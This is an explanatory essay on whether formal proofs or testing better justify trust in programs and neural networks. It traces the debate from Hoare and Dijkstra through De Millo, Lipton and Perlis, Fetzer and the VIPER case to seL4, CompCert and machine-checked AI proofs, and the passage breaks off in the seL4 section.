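# Formal Proof and Empirical Testing as Grounds for Trusting Learned Systems

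## What do a proof and a test each show about a program?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, with a machine checking the steps, to show that a model of a program satisfies its specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. Testing, which is older and much more common, means running the program on some inputs and checking whether the answers are right. Computer scientists have disputed since the 1970s which gives better grounds for relying on software. Well-known critiques in 1979 and 1988 denied that program proofs could create trust. The seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler have since become the standard examples of verified software in real use. The dispute now extends to learned systems, which are programs, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes mainly from parameters fitted to data rather than from instructions a programmer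 wrote.

The idea of proving theorems about programs took shape in the late 1960s. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) set out axioms and rules of inference for such proofs, modeled on geometry. Even a very small program shows what such a proof adds to a test.

### One function, ten tests and a proof

The following C function returns the larger of two integers, x and y. It returns x if x is greater than y, and y otherwise.

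`int max(int x, int y) { return (x > y) ? x : y; }`

*ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, Prevosto's introduction to a notation for specifying C programs, specifies this function with two clauses. The result must be at least as large as both x and y, and it must equal x or y.

Suppose a function should return the larger of two integers, x and y. An engineer tests it on ten pairs, including a negative pair, an equal pair and a pair with a zero, and gets ten right answers. The engineer now knows that the function was right on those ten pairs. With ordinary 32-bit integers, there are 2^64 possible pairs, or about 18 billion billion, and testing the rest at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. A wrong function can easily pass the ten tests. For example, one version subtracts y from x and returns x if the difference is positive and y otherwise. This works for everyday numbers, but if x is two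 billion and y is minus two billion, the difference is too large for a 32-bit integer. In a language like Java, it wraps round to a negative number, and the function returns y, the smaller input.

Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a similar case, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Checking all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that nobody could show that the multiplier was correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope was to reason from its structure. His best-known remark, that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", follows from this argument. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes an exception. If there are few enough possible inputs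 to try every one, passing all the tests proves the function correct.

The proof for `max` takes a few lines. If x is greater than y, the function returns x. Otherwise, y is at least as large as x, and the function returns y. In both cases the answer is one of the two inputs and neither input exceeds it, which is the whole specification. Every pair of integers falls under one of these cases, so the conclusion holds for all 2^64 pairs. Programs with loops also need an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves, so it is still true at the end. For large programs, the arguments become too long for people to check reliably, so engineers use a proof assistant, software such as Isabelle, Rocq or Lean that checks each step.

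Testers also look at a program's structure, and often choose tests that together run every line. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues give a C fragment that shows the limits of this. It divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. The tests x = 4, y = 2 and x = 8, y = 16 run every line and take both branches. The fragment still divides by zero when x is −1 and y is 0, or when x is 0 and y is −1. Any tester would think to try zero here, but in a large program nobody can be sure of having thought of every input that causes a failure.

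Size also matters because, as Dijkstra noted, if each of N components has probability p of being correct, the whole program has a probability of roughly p^N. If a thousand components are each 99.9% likely to be correct, there is only about a 37% chance that they all are.

### Specification, model and trusted computing base

What a proof establishes depends first on the specification. In *Program Reasoning*, a set of teaching slides, Swaminathan (2020) drops the second clause from the specification of `max`, leaving only the requirement that the result be no smaller than either input. He then writes a faulty function that returns the second number plus one whenever the first is not the larger. Frama-C, a tool for verifying C programs, reports that this function meets the weakened specification. The report is accurate except when the second number is the largest integer, to which the machine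 cannot add one. Testing the function on 3 and 7 would have exposed the mistake, because it returns 8, which anybody can see is wrong. A tester can recognise a wrong answer without having written down a general rule for what the function should return.

Prevosto expects most specifications in real projects to have gaps of this kind, and holds that how complete one should be depends on its use. His next example is a function that should put two stored numbers in order, with the specification that the first must end up no larger than the second. A function that overwrites both numbers with zero satisfies it. Even the two-clause specification of `max` is partial, because it doesn't forbid the function to alter data elsewhere in memory. In a recent example, according to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI translated a version of the compression library zlib from C into Lean and proved it correct.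 The theorem is that compressing and then decompressing data gives back the original, provided the data fit within a stated maximum size. A "compressor" that left its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The translated library also passed the test suite, which is a different kind of evidence.

A proof also depends on its model of how the computer behaves. The two-case argument about `max` treats x and y as ordinary numbers, but a computer can represent only some numbers. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug this caused in binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the entry, and repeating. Jon Bentley had proved a version of it correct in the textbook *Programming Pearls* and then tested it. The program found the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. In a list of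 about a billion entries or more, that sum can exceed the largest machine integer and turn negative. The bug went unnoticed for two decades in the book and for about nine years in the standard Java library, where Bloch had written the same line. A reader pointed out that Bloch's first suggested repair for C was also unsafe under the language's rules.

The bug counts against testing as well as proof, because the tests missed it too. Nobody in the 1980s had a list long enough to trigger it. A proof that models machine integers faithfully does find errors of this type. *Proof of Programs with Frama-C* (Kosmatov, Prevosto and Signoles, 2013) shows one failing on a function for absolute values that looks obviously right. The smallest 32-bit integer is −2^31 and the largest is 2^31 − 1, so the smallest has no positive counterpart. Dijkstra had already given a general answer to complaints about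 idealised arithmetic, which was to state explicitly what properties of the machine the proof relies on, and somebody must then make sure that the machine has them.

A program that has been proved correct may still contain bugs. Donald Knuth allowed for this in a memo on a data structure that he circulated in March 1977. Its last sentence, he recalls in *Frequently Asked Questions*, warned readers to beware of bugs in the code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it."

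The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a proof's conclusion to hold of the running system, but that nobody has proved. For their kernel proof, Klein and colleagues listed the C compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the code that starts the kernel. The specification and the software that checked the proof also belong on the list. Klein and colleagues thought an error in the checking software was extremely unlikely to matter, because the part of Isabelle that does the checking is small and anyone worried could write a second checker in a few hundred lines. But checkers do have errors. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Lean's developers encourage outsiders to build independent checkers,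 and several exist.

Tests can also find bugs in the trusted computing base, which a proof leaves out. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from April 2026, describes an attempt to break a verified zlib by fuzzing, which means running a program automatically on very many generated inputs in search of crashes or wrong results. Over 105 million runs, the verified code produced no memory errors. The fuzzing found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. A test runs the compiler's output on a real processor with all the supporting code, so a fault in any of these can make it fail, whether or not anybody listed them as assumptions. However, a test still covers only the cases somebody tried.

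### Neural networks

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each possible label. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which applies `max` to the sum and zero, so it returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

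Three such units can compute the maximum of any two numbers x and y. The units compute ReLU(x − y), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), and the maximum is the first result plus the second minus the third. The second minus the third equals y, and the first adds the amount, if any, by which x exceeds y. For x = 7 and y = 3, the sum is 4 + 3 − 0 = 7.

In practice, a training program sets the weights. It starts with random values and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on a collection of examples. A network trained on pairs of numbers might end up multiplying the first unit's output by 1.02 instead of 1, and would then answer 7.08. This network would violate the specification of `max` whenever x is the larger number. It would still be accurate enough for many purposes, so an engineer would want to know how large the error gets and on which inputs.

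Most networks have no exact specification. Engineers train a network to recognise pedestrians because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show one, and for the same reason nobody can write the theorem that the network recognises them correctly. Inspecting the weights does not help, because no programmer chose them and they come with no explanation of their values. When a programmer repairs one function in ordinary software, the rest of the code stays the same, so much of the old evidence still applies. Retraining a network can change every weight at once, and earlier proofs and test results are then, strictly speaking, about a different program.

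Networks can also fail on adversarial examples. These are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies them even though it classified the originals correctly. Tests on ordinary images seldom reveal these failures, because the alterations come from a deliberate search.

Adversarial examples gave researchers a precise property to prove, called local robustness. A network is locally robust at a given input if its classification stays the same for every input within a stated distance. This property can be written as a formula without defining what the network should recognise, such as a pedestrian, but a network that gives a photograph and all its nearby variants the same wrong label also satisfies it. Testing cannot check every input within even a small distance. If each pixel in a 100-by-100 greyscale picture can stay the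 same or become one shade lighter or darker, there are 3^10,000 variants, a number with more than 4,700 digits.

A program that tries to prove or refute such a property is a verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the usual definitions, under which a verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Neither is worth much alone, because a verifier that always answered "unknown" would be sound and one that always answered "true" would be complete. Szász and colleagues note that a search for adversarial examples is complete if it runs on the network as deployed and answers "true" when it finds none. The search is not sound because it can miss an adversarial example that exists, which is Dijkstra's point about testing. They also find the binary-search problem in verifiers, which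 analyse a network as a function on real numbers although the deployed network computes with rounded ones.

The kind of evidence that justifies relying on a learned system depends on the claim. To show that a network's label for one photograph stays the same under every small alteration, we need a proof, because the claim covers all the inputs in a region. The claim that the network mislabels fewer than one in a thousand photographs from a certain camera is about frequency, and only photographs from that camera can support it. A passenger in a self-driving car wants to know whether it will notice a pedestrian. Nobody has a specification for that or a complete list of cases to try, and much of the disagreement about trusting learned systems is over how far evidence for the narrower claims supports this broader one.

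## Why did critics argue that program proofs could not create trust?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made the best-known attack on proving programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They agreed that the point of verifying a program is to make people more confident that it works, but argued that no proof does that by itself, even in mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, argued about it and used the result. The critics argued that nobody would ever do this for a program proof, so verification was "bound to fail".

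Six months later the magazine printed ten pages of readers' letters, *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Nine of the eleven letters broadly supported the article. Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer, who both worked on verification, wrote the other two, which raised most of the objections people have made to the article since.

### Readers and machines

De Millo and colleagues began with published proofs that turned out to be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then found another proof of the American result, and the Japanese group withdrew to think about it. De Millo and colleagues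 argued that other mathematicians correct such errors without writing the proofs out in formal logic.

On this account, a proof is a message to other mathematicians. A mathematician explains it to colleagues at a blackboard and, if they find it interesting, writes it up and sends it to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, producing new versions. Others generalise the theorem or apply it in a different branch of mathematics, and confidence grows if no contradiction turns up. Gauss alone found at least six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers. Mathematicians treat a theorem as established only after a good deal of this retelling and reuse.

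A program verification is a very long chain of small, easy steps. De Millo and colleagues printed a single condition from the verification of a fast Fourier transform, a standard routine for analysing signals. The condition is a dense block of symbols, which they described as "not what we would call pleasant reading". They also imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification. They argued that nobody would sketch such a verification for a friend or borrow an idea from it, as mathematicians do with proofs, so people could only take it on faith or ignore it.

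Lamport replied that "a general election" does not decide whether a theorem follows from its axioms. He compared programmers who only test with geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. In his view, a program that had passed some tests but came with no argument for its correctness was a conjecture. He added that mathematicians do not convince each other with test cases, so if programs should meet the standards of ordinary mathematics, the ACM should make programmers convince readers that the programs it published were correct.

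Maurer had a counterexample to the claim that nobody gets excited about a verification. A colleague could not prove that a certain short sorting program always stops. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers, comparing each number with the next. If the two are in order, it steps forward. If they are not, it swaps them and then steps back, or forward if it is already at the start of the list. Because its position goes up and down, counting how far it has got is not enough to prove that it stops. Maurer was a mile down the highway when he saw the answer, and he turned back to tell his colleague.

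The proof that the program stops uses U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. The quantity 2U − I + 99 falls at every step. When the program steps forward without a swap, I rises by one, so the quantity falls by one. A swap lowers U by one, which takes two off the quantity, and the step back then adds one, for a net fall of one. After a swap at the start of the list, the program steps forward instead, so the quantity falls by three. The quantity is a whole number and cannot go below zero while the program is running, so the program must stop.

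De Millo and colleagues replied that Maurer's example supported their argument, since he had enjoyed the puzzle because the program was short and clean. They asked whether he would have turned his car around for a report generator in an accounting package. They had seen such code and found it valuable but very boring. They were probably right about that. People will study the proofs of interesting algorithms, but most software isn't interesting in this way.

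A better reply is that a machine can do the checking. Maurer compared verifiers with compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions. Nobody reads those instructions, because people trust the compiler. De Millo and colleagues had ruled out automatic verification. They cited a result that a computer able to decide every statement of up to a thousand bits, in even a simple mathematical theory, would have to fill the observable universe. Maurer answered that the result didn't show how hard any particular statement is. By the same reasoning, he wrote, nobody could prove that any particular program halts, because no method works for all programs. People could also give the verifier the main ideas of a proof, and lemmas that others had already proved, and leave it to check the details. De Millo and colleagues had cited *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt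 to derive mathematics from logic, as evidence that formal proof was impossible in practice. Maurer estimated that a computer of the time could check its 1,907 pages in under two hours.

Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, judged the predictions of 1979 "largely refuted". By then, mathematicians had used proof assistants to write and check formal proofs, 30,000 to 75,000 lines long, of several well-known theorems, including the four-colour theorem, whose proof Kempe had got wrong. Human reviewers, by contrast, had struggled with Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The proof relied on a large amount of computation. After three years, the reviewers for the *Annals of Mathematics* reported that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly, and Hales began a project to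 have a machine check it.

Asperti and colleagues point out that a traditional proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why. A computer can do the certifying and leave people to look for the explanation. They did not want machines to replace discussion among mathematicians, partly because mistaken proofs have often led to good mathematics. Formalizing proofs was also still slow, and they cite an estimate that it takes about a week to put one page of textbook mathematics into a form that a machine can check.

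Lipton (2019), one of the article's three authors, looked back on it forty years later with mixed feelings in *A Polemical Overreach?*. He still holds that a proof should do more than show that something is correct. He compares Hales's result with Maryna Viazovska's proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Other mathematicians understood her proof within days, and within a week she and four others had adapted it to settle the question in 24 dimensions. This is a good reason for mathematicians to value her proof more highly, but it matters much less for software. An aircraft passenger needs the flight-control program to be correct and doesn't need its proof to advance mathematics. For that purpose, a dull machine-checked proof is as good as an elegant one.

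### Requirements and specifications

A machine that checks a proof does not check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. De Millo and colleagues called this a fundamental logical objection. People begin with an informal idea of what a program should do, and the program is formal, so at some point somebody must move from one to the other informally. The specifications of real systems are also very long. The payroll of the French national railway used more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specifications of compilers and operating systems filled volumes that nobody believed were complete.

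They also argued that proving a program agrees with its specification is informative only if people wrote the two independently. In real projects, when a program fails, programmers change it to fit the specification or change the specification in response to the failure. After enough rounds of this, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

Maurer accepted that the first step is informal. He distinguished program correctness, where the program satisfies its specification, from specification correctness, where the specification is what the users wanted. Nobody can prove specification correctness, and he thought that most bugs in practice were errors in the specification. But he held that both kinds of correctness are necessary, so it is still worth proving that a program satisfies its specification.

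Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical and economic software, made the same distinction in his letter but drew the opposite conclusion. In his experience, adequate testing always found the serious programming errors, while mistakes in the specification often meant rewriting much of the system. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, whose staff spent an average of 48% of their hours maintaining and enhancing existing programs. Of that time, 60% went on enhancements for users, better documentation and greater efficiency, and only 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. On these figures, even a perfect method of preventing programming errors would have saved about 8% of staff time. But staff hours are a poor measure of how much errors matter in systems such as air-traffic control, where one error can kill people, and verifiers thought the expense was justified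 for systems of this kind.

Another letter, from Joshua Turner, argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a program, about as long as the original and just as likely to contain mistakes. De Millo and colleagues agreed, and asked why anybody would bother to write the program if the specification were more reliable. One answer is that a specification need not say how to compute the result. How much shorter this makes it, and so how strong Turner's objection is, depends on the software. A line or two can require that a sorted list be in order and contain the same items as before, while a program that sorts quickly is much longer. A specification for the railway payroll would be hardly shorter than the program, because it too would have to include all 3,000 rates.

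The argument started again in 2010. In *More Debate, Please!* (2010), Moshe Vardi, then the magazine's editor-in-chief, recalled that the article had persuaded many computer scientists that formal verification was a futile area of research. He called the article "rather misguided" in hindsight and pointed to Turing Awards for later work in the field. One went to Amir Pnueli for a logic of programs that run continuously, and another to three inventors of model checking, an automatic way to verify such programs.

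De Millo and Lipton replied in a letter, *Too Much Debate?* (2010), that they stood by their predictions that human-written proofs of real systems would not work, because nobody would read them, and that formally specifying real systems would remain impossibly difficult. They asked where the formal specifications were for Windows 7 or for the thousands of iPhone apps that people downloaded every day. They also suggested that verification researchers had used the article's arguments, without credit, to set themselves more modest goals.

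The prediction about human-written proofs is narrower than their claims in 1979, when they also said that an automatic verifier, if anyone could build one, would never print "VERIFIED" for a real program. Machine checking has since made that claim out of date. The prediction about specifications has held up better. Researchers have since specified and verified a kernel and a compiler, so "impossibly" was too strong, but most software still has no formal specification, and the problem is even harder for neural networks. In 2019 Lipton asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" Nobody can prove it as one proves a theorem, although people can review a specification and test it on examples. The 1979 article still has supporters. *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), a blog post, describes an event at which De Millo, Lipton and the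 moderator all agreed, and its writer thought that the article's points had held up.

### Programs that change

De Millo and colleagues also argued that proofs do not last, because real programs keep changing. Changing one line of a program, or even one bit, can break it in unpredicted ways, while a much larger change sometimes makes no visible difference. They saw no reason to think that the proof of one version would help with the next, or that a large system could be proved by adding up proofs of its parts. The specifications of real systems could change daily or hourly, unlike those of algorithms, which stay the same for decades or even centuries. Somebody might be willing to spend two or three years verifying an important program if it were going to stay the same.

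Maurer called this one of the most important fallacies in the article. A plausible but wrong change can ruin a correct program, and no proof of the changed program should then succeed. But if the programmer makes the change carefully, most of the old proof survives. Each subroutine has an entry assertion, which states what must be true when it starts, and an exit assertion, which states what will be true when it finishes. Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list by calling `max` repeatedly. Its proof uses only the specification of `max`, so a programmer can replace the code inside `max` with a faster version and prove just that the new code meets the same specification. A program with a main part and n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, and a change to one subroutine usually affects one of them.

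Maurer made this claim for programs whose subroutines pass data to each other in simple ways. He conceded that the methods of the time were doubtful where a subroutine can alter its caller's variables. He offered to prove a two-page check-printing program correct for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not worth the money.

In 1979, De Millo and colleagues could point out that nobody had yet verified a working system, which was strong evidence for their side. Their argument about program changes was weaker, because a computer can automatically recheck all the unchanged proofs after each edit, whereas a human reader would have to work out what the change had affected. However, Maurer's reply depends on a program having parts with their own specifications, which the layers of a neural network generally lack.

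### The Titanic effect

De Millo and colleagues thought that even a reliable verifier might do harm, because designers who believe that a system cannot fail tend to remove the redundancy that would limit the damage if it did. The article's name for this was the Titanic effect, stated as a law that the severity of a failure is proportional to the designer's belief that it cannot happen. The evidence came from Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers had written that they expected all Euclid programs to be verified, and so had made no special provision for handling run-time errors.

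According to the article, the programmer who received the message would know that the program was formally correct, but not within what limits it worked or what happened outside them. Maurer replied that the limits are part of the theorem. The entry assertion states what must be true for the program to work, and a program can check its own input against this assertion before continuing. He expected verified programs to cause a different kind of trouble by doing exactly what their specifications required. Such a program might send a customer a check for $0.00 because its specification did not rule this out.

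Maurer was right about what a careful reader can learn from a proof, but the Titanic effect concerns people who see only the word "verified". De Millo and colleagues had no data on whether verified systems fail worse than others, and in 1979 there were no verified systems to study. But the Euclid notes show that competent designers left out a safeguard because they expected proofs to make it unnecessary.

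The critics wanted something like ordinary engineering instead. They wrote that engineers build reliable bridges even though nobody can deduce that a bridge will stand. Engineers do this by examining and improving on one another's work, and by never taking "reliable" to mean "perfect". The article's example from computing was SYNCHEM, a program for working out how to synthesise organic chemicals. If it synthesises the chemical, it works, and no proof of correctness could improve on that standard. The article also recommended that programmers work in teams where other people see their code, and that they reuse general structures, such as the algorithms that Donald Knuth collected and analysed. As more people use and study a general structure, every program that contains it becomes more reliable.

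These methods are sensible, but they can also fail. Bentley's binary search was a general structure of this kind, and its overflow bug went unnoticed for a long time even though many programmers had read and reused the code. De Millo and colleagues complained that there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that verification worked as well as even casual testing. That complaint was fair in 1979, but they also had no objective evidence that social processes worked better than proof.

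The article's remedy also turned out to apply to verification itself. Harvey Abramson, another of the letter writers, asked who would verify the verifier, and whether anybody would believe a verifier that had verified itself. People trust the small checkers inside proof assistants partly for social reasons, since many others have examined and used them. A reader can therefore have reason to trust a 20,000-line proof without ever opening it.

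### Proofs about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a more radical argument in *Program Verification*, published in the same magazine. He claimed that a generally applicable and completely reliable method of guaranteeing what programs will do "is not even a theoretical possibility". An algorithm is an abstract structure, so we can prove things about it with certainty. But a program, as he used the word, makes a physical computer do things, and we can learn what a physical object does only from experience, which never gives certainty. So no deduction can guarantee what will happen when a computer runs a program.

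His main target was Hoare, who wrote in 1969 that programming is an exact science and that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it. The mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out that a widely used version of this quotation omitted the phrase "in any given environment". Dudley added that Hoare wrote in 1986 that computers are mathematical machines, but then admitted that all the actual evidence was against this. Hoare's view was therefore less extreme than the quotations suggested.

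Ten researchers, including David Gries and Nancy Leveson, responded with an angry letter, which the magazine printed under the heading *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They accused Fetzer of attacking a parody. They wrote that verifiers did not promise an absolute guarantee about programs running on hardware, and that many technical papers set out the limits of proofs. They also said he had ignored a large body of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that compilers and hardware are also physical things in the relevant sense, so the same limit applied to them. He denied having called verification useless, but said nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform. The editor, Peter Denning, defended the decision to publish and noted that the article had gone through four reviewers and four rounds of revision.

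Both sides accepted that a proof is about a model of the computer, but they disagreed about how much this matters. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Barwise pointed out that every application of mathematics has the same gap between the model and the thing modeled. A theorem about planetary orbits describes a mathematical model, and it applies to real planets to the extent that the model fits them. Barwise used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for treating the model and the thing as the same, and he thought Fetzer's opponents were more prone to this than Fetzer was. But he did not accept that the gap made verification hopeless. People build computers and understand them well, so models of computers fit better than most.

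The letters included a similar reply from William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young, whom Barwise quotes. A physical AND gate, which is meant to output 1 only when both inputs are 1, does not always behave like the logical function it represents. They argued that the difference is too small for Fetzer's objection to matter, and that denying any useful relation between the gate and the function would mean denying that physical science is possible.

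Barwise worried more about the computer's surroundings. Showing that a whole system does its job requires a reliable model of its users and the situations it meets, and he wrote that modelling the computer is easy by comparison. Many bugs in programs that people use come from situations that nobody foresaw. His conclusion is close to the 1979 article's most lasting point, that the hardest step comes before any proof begins.

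Later commentators have mostly been unsympathetic to Fetzer. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that the argument works only against somebody who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. Peter Ladkin, who works on system safety, wrote in a 2019 mailing list post (subject line *Fetzer*) that the argument fails because it leaves out specifications. The blogger egdaylight, however, defends the distinction and complains that computer scientists often say "program" when they mean a mathematical model of one.

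Another objection is that Fetzer's reasoning undermines itself. He presents a deductive argument and expects readers to accept its conclusion. But readers follow an argument with their brains, which are physical, and by his own standard nobody can be certain that a physical thing has carried out a deduction correctly. Fetzer could reply that he denied only certainty, and that readers can be fairly confident they have followed an argument, but a verifier can likewise be fairly confident that a computer has run a program correctly.

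Fetzer's argument also gives no reason to prefer testing. We rely on experience, not logic, when we conclude that a chip that gave the right answer on Tuesday will give the same answer on Wednesday. Software is especially hard to test because its behavior in a few tests is a poor guide to its behavior in other conditions. Paulson notes that a short drive is enough to judge how an ordinary car would handle a steep hill or a dirt road. He compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

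### The VIPER microprocessor

The difference between a model and a physical device soon became a legal matter. In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems whose failure could kill people. Publicity for the chip claimed that its design had a mathematical proof. Avra Cohn, a researcher at Cambridge, did the main formal proofs with the proof assistant HOL.

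The designers had described VIPER at several levels of detail. The top level specified the effect of each instruction. Below it, one model set out the stages of carrying out an instruction, and a more detailed one, the block model, described the main components and their connections. Cohn proved that the model of the stages agreed with the top level, but her technical report described a proof for the block model that was only partly complete. Her proofs did not cover the individual logic gates or the manufactured chip.

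Cohn herself warned against making too much of this. In a 1989 paper, *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, she argued that a proof can relate one description of a device to another, but that logic does not apply directly to the silicon or to the designers' intentions. Paulson prefers her criticism of exaggerated claims to Fetzer's. The ten researchers who opposed Fetzer cited her VIPER report, and Fetzer praised her forthcoming paper for its sensitivity to the issues. He was surprised, though, that she had joined two Cambridge colleagues in rejecting his analysis.

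*Mechanizing Proof* (2001), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, describes the lawsuit that followed. Charter Technologies, a small company that had bought rights to exploit VIPER, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the claims of proof had misled the company. Charter went into liquidation before the case came to trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof.

The lawsuit was about how the evidence was described, and did not depend on VIPER having failed in use. It supports Fetzer's practical worry that people will take a proof to guarantee more than it does. However, readers of Cohn's reports could fairly easily find out how much she had proved, because a formal proof has to state exactly which two descriptions it relates. A buyer who sees only the word "proved" in an advertisement does not have that information.

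### Machine-checked proofs by AI

In 2026 AI systems produced important proofs that machines had checked before most mathematicians could read them, which gives a new way to test the social thesis of 1979. In October OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve, meaning that the time multiplies with each fixed increase in the problem's size. The refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

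Those researchers were restating a proof in their own terms, which the 1979 article by De Millo and colleagues described as part of how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. The machine had already verified that the conclusion followed, but a simpler proof made the new algorithm easier to understand and build on. Researchers also had to work out the consequences, because many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis and lost their support.

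The Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient program can approximate the best solution to certain problems, had a similar reception. OpenAI released an AI proof of it in October, with a formal version for Lean. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction is completely new. Someone had to know the earlier attempts to see this, and a proof checker cannot compare a proof with them.

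People also have to decide which theorem is worth proving. In September 2026, OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Terence Tao, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), discusses a later proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge that needs no outside force. A checker can confirm both proofs, but a mathematician has to explain what the later one adds. A checker also could not settle the dispute over credit for the September result. *Why would you ruin your career?* (*Live Science*, September 2026) reports that Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and that OpenAI denied having seen that work.

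The claim that people cannot trust a proof without reading it has therefore held up poorly. Lean can check a proof's steps without human readers, though people still have to explain the proof and judge its importance. Somebody must also read the theorem's statement, because Lean would accept a valid proof about a badly defined version of 3-SAT. This is manageable for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the definitions of 3-SAT and running time are short and thousands of computer scientists know what they should be. The specification of a payroll system with 3,000 pay rates is much longer, and perhaps only a few people in the payroll office could tell whether it was right.

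## What happened when a kernel and a compiler were proved correct?

In 2009, thirty years after the article by De Millo and colleagues, an Australian group finished a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a complete operating-system kernel, matches its specification. Xavier Leroy led a similar effort on CompCert, an optimizing compiler for C. People have used both programs and searched them for bugs for well over a decade.

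### seL4's chain of proofs

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full access to the hardware, so one bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. seL4 has about 10,000, because it is a microkernel. It controls access to memory and the processor, passes messages between programs, and leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs.

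Klein and colleagues worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines the effect of each system call (a request from a program to the kernel), but not how the kernel achieves it. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The third is the C code, which the group wrote by hand so that it would run fast.

The Isabelle proof shows that the C code refines the executable specification, which in turn refines the abstract one. One description refines another if the other allows everything it can do. For example, if a specification lets the kernel run any waiting program next, code that always picks the longest-waiting program refines it, but code that sometimes picks a finished program does not. Because of the proof, people can learn how the kernel behaves by studying the abstract specification instead of the C code. The proof also implies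 that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows a null pointer, if the proof's assumptions hold.

Most of the work went into invariants, which took about 80% of the effort in the first refinement step. In a kernel, invariants have to remain true after every system call that any program can make. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 of them. One is that if a program has permission to reply to a second program, the second must be waiting for the reply. Code that deletes something elsewhere in memory could break this rule, so the proof has to cover every operation, even those unrelated to replies.

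All this concerned C code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. The usual compiler, GCC, has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and no proof of correctness. The group tried CompCert instead, and at first the verified kernel crashed. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) attributes the crash to the group's instructions for linking, the step that joins compiled pieces into one program, rather than to CompCert. The instructions relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. This was easy to fix, but CompCert's theorem also covers only programs that obey the rules of standard C, and the kernel breaks some of them by design, for example by treating integers as memory addresses.

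Klein et al. therefore used translation validation, which means checking a compiler's output for one program instead of proving the compiler correct for all programs. A tool first converts each function in the compiled binary into a mathematical function, using a model of the ARM processor's instructions that researchers had compared extensively with real chips. Other tools then translate this function and the matching C function, as defined in the Isabelle proof, into the same simple language. Finally, two automatic solvers try to prove that the binary version does only what the C version allows. For loops, the tool looks for matching points in the two versions and proves by induction that the versions still correspond each time they reach those points.

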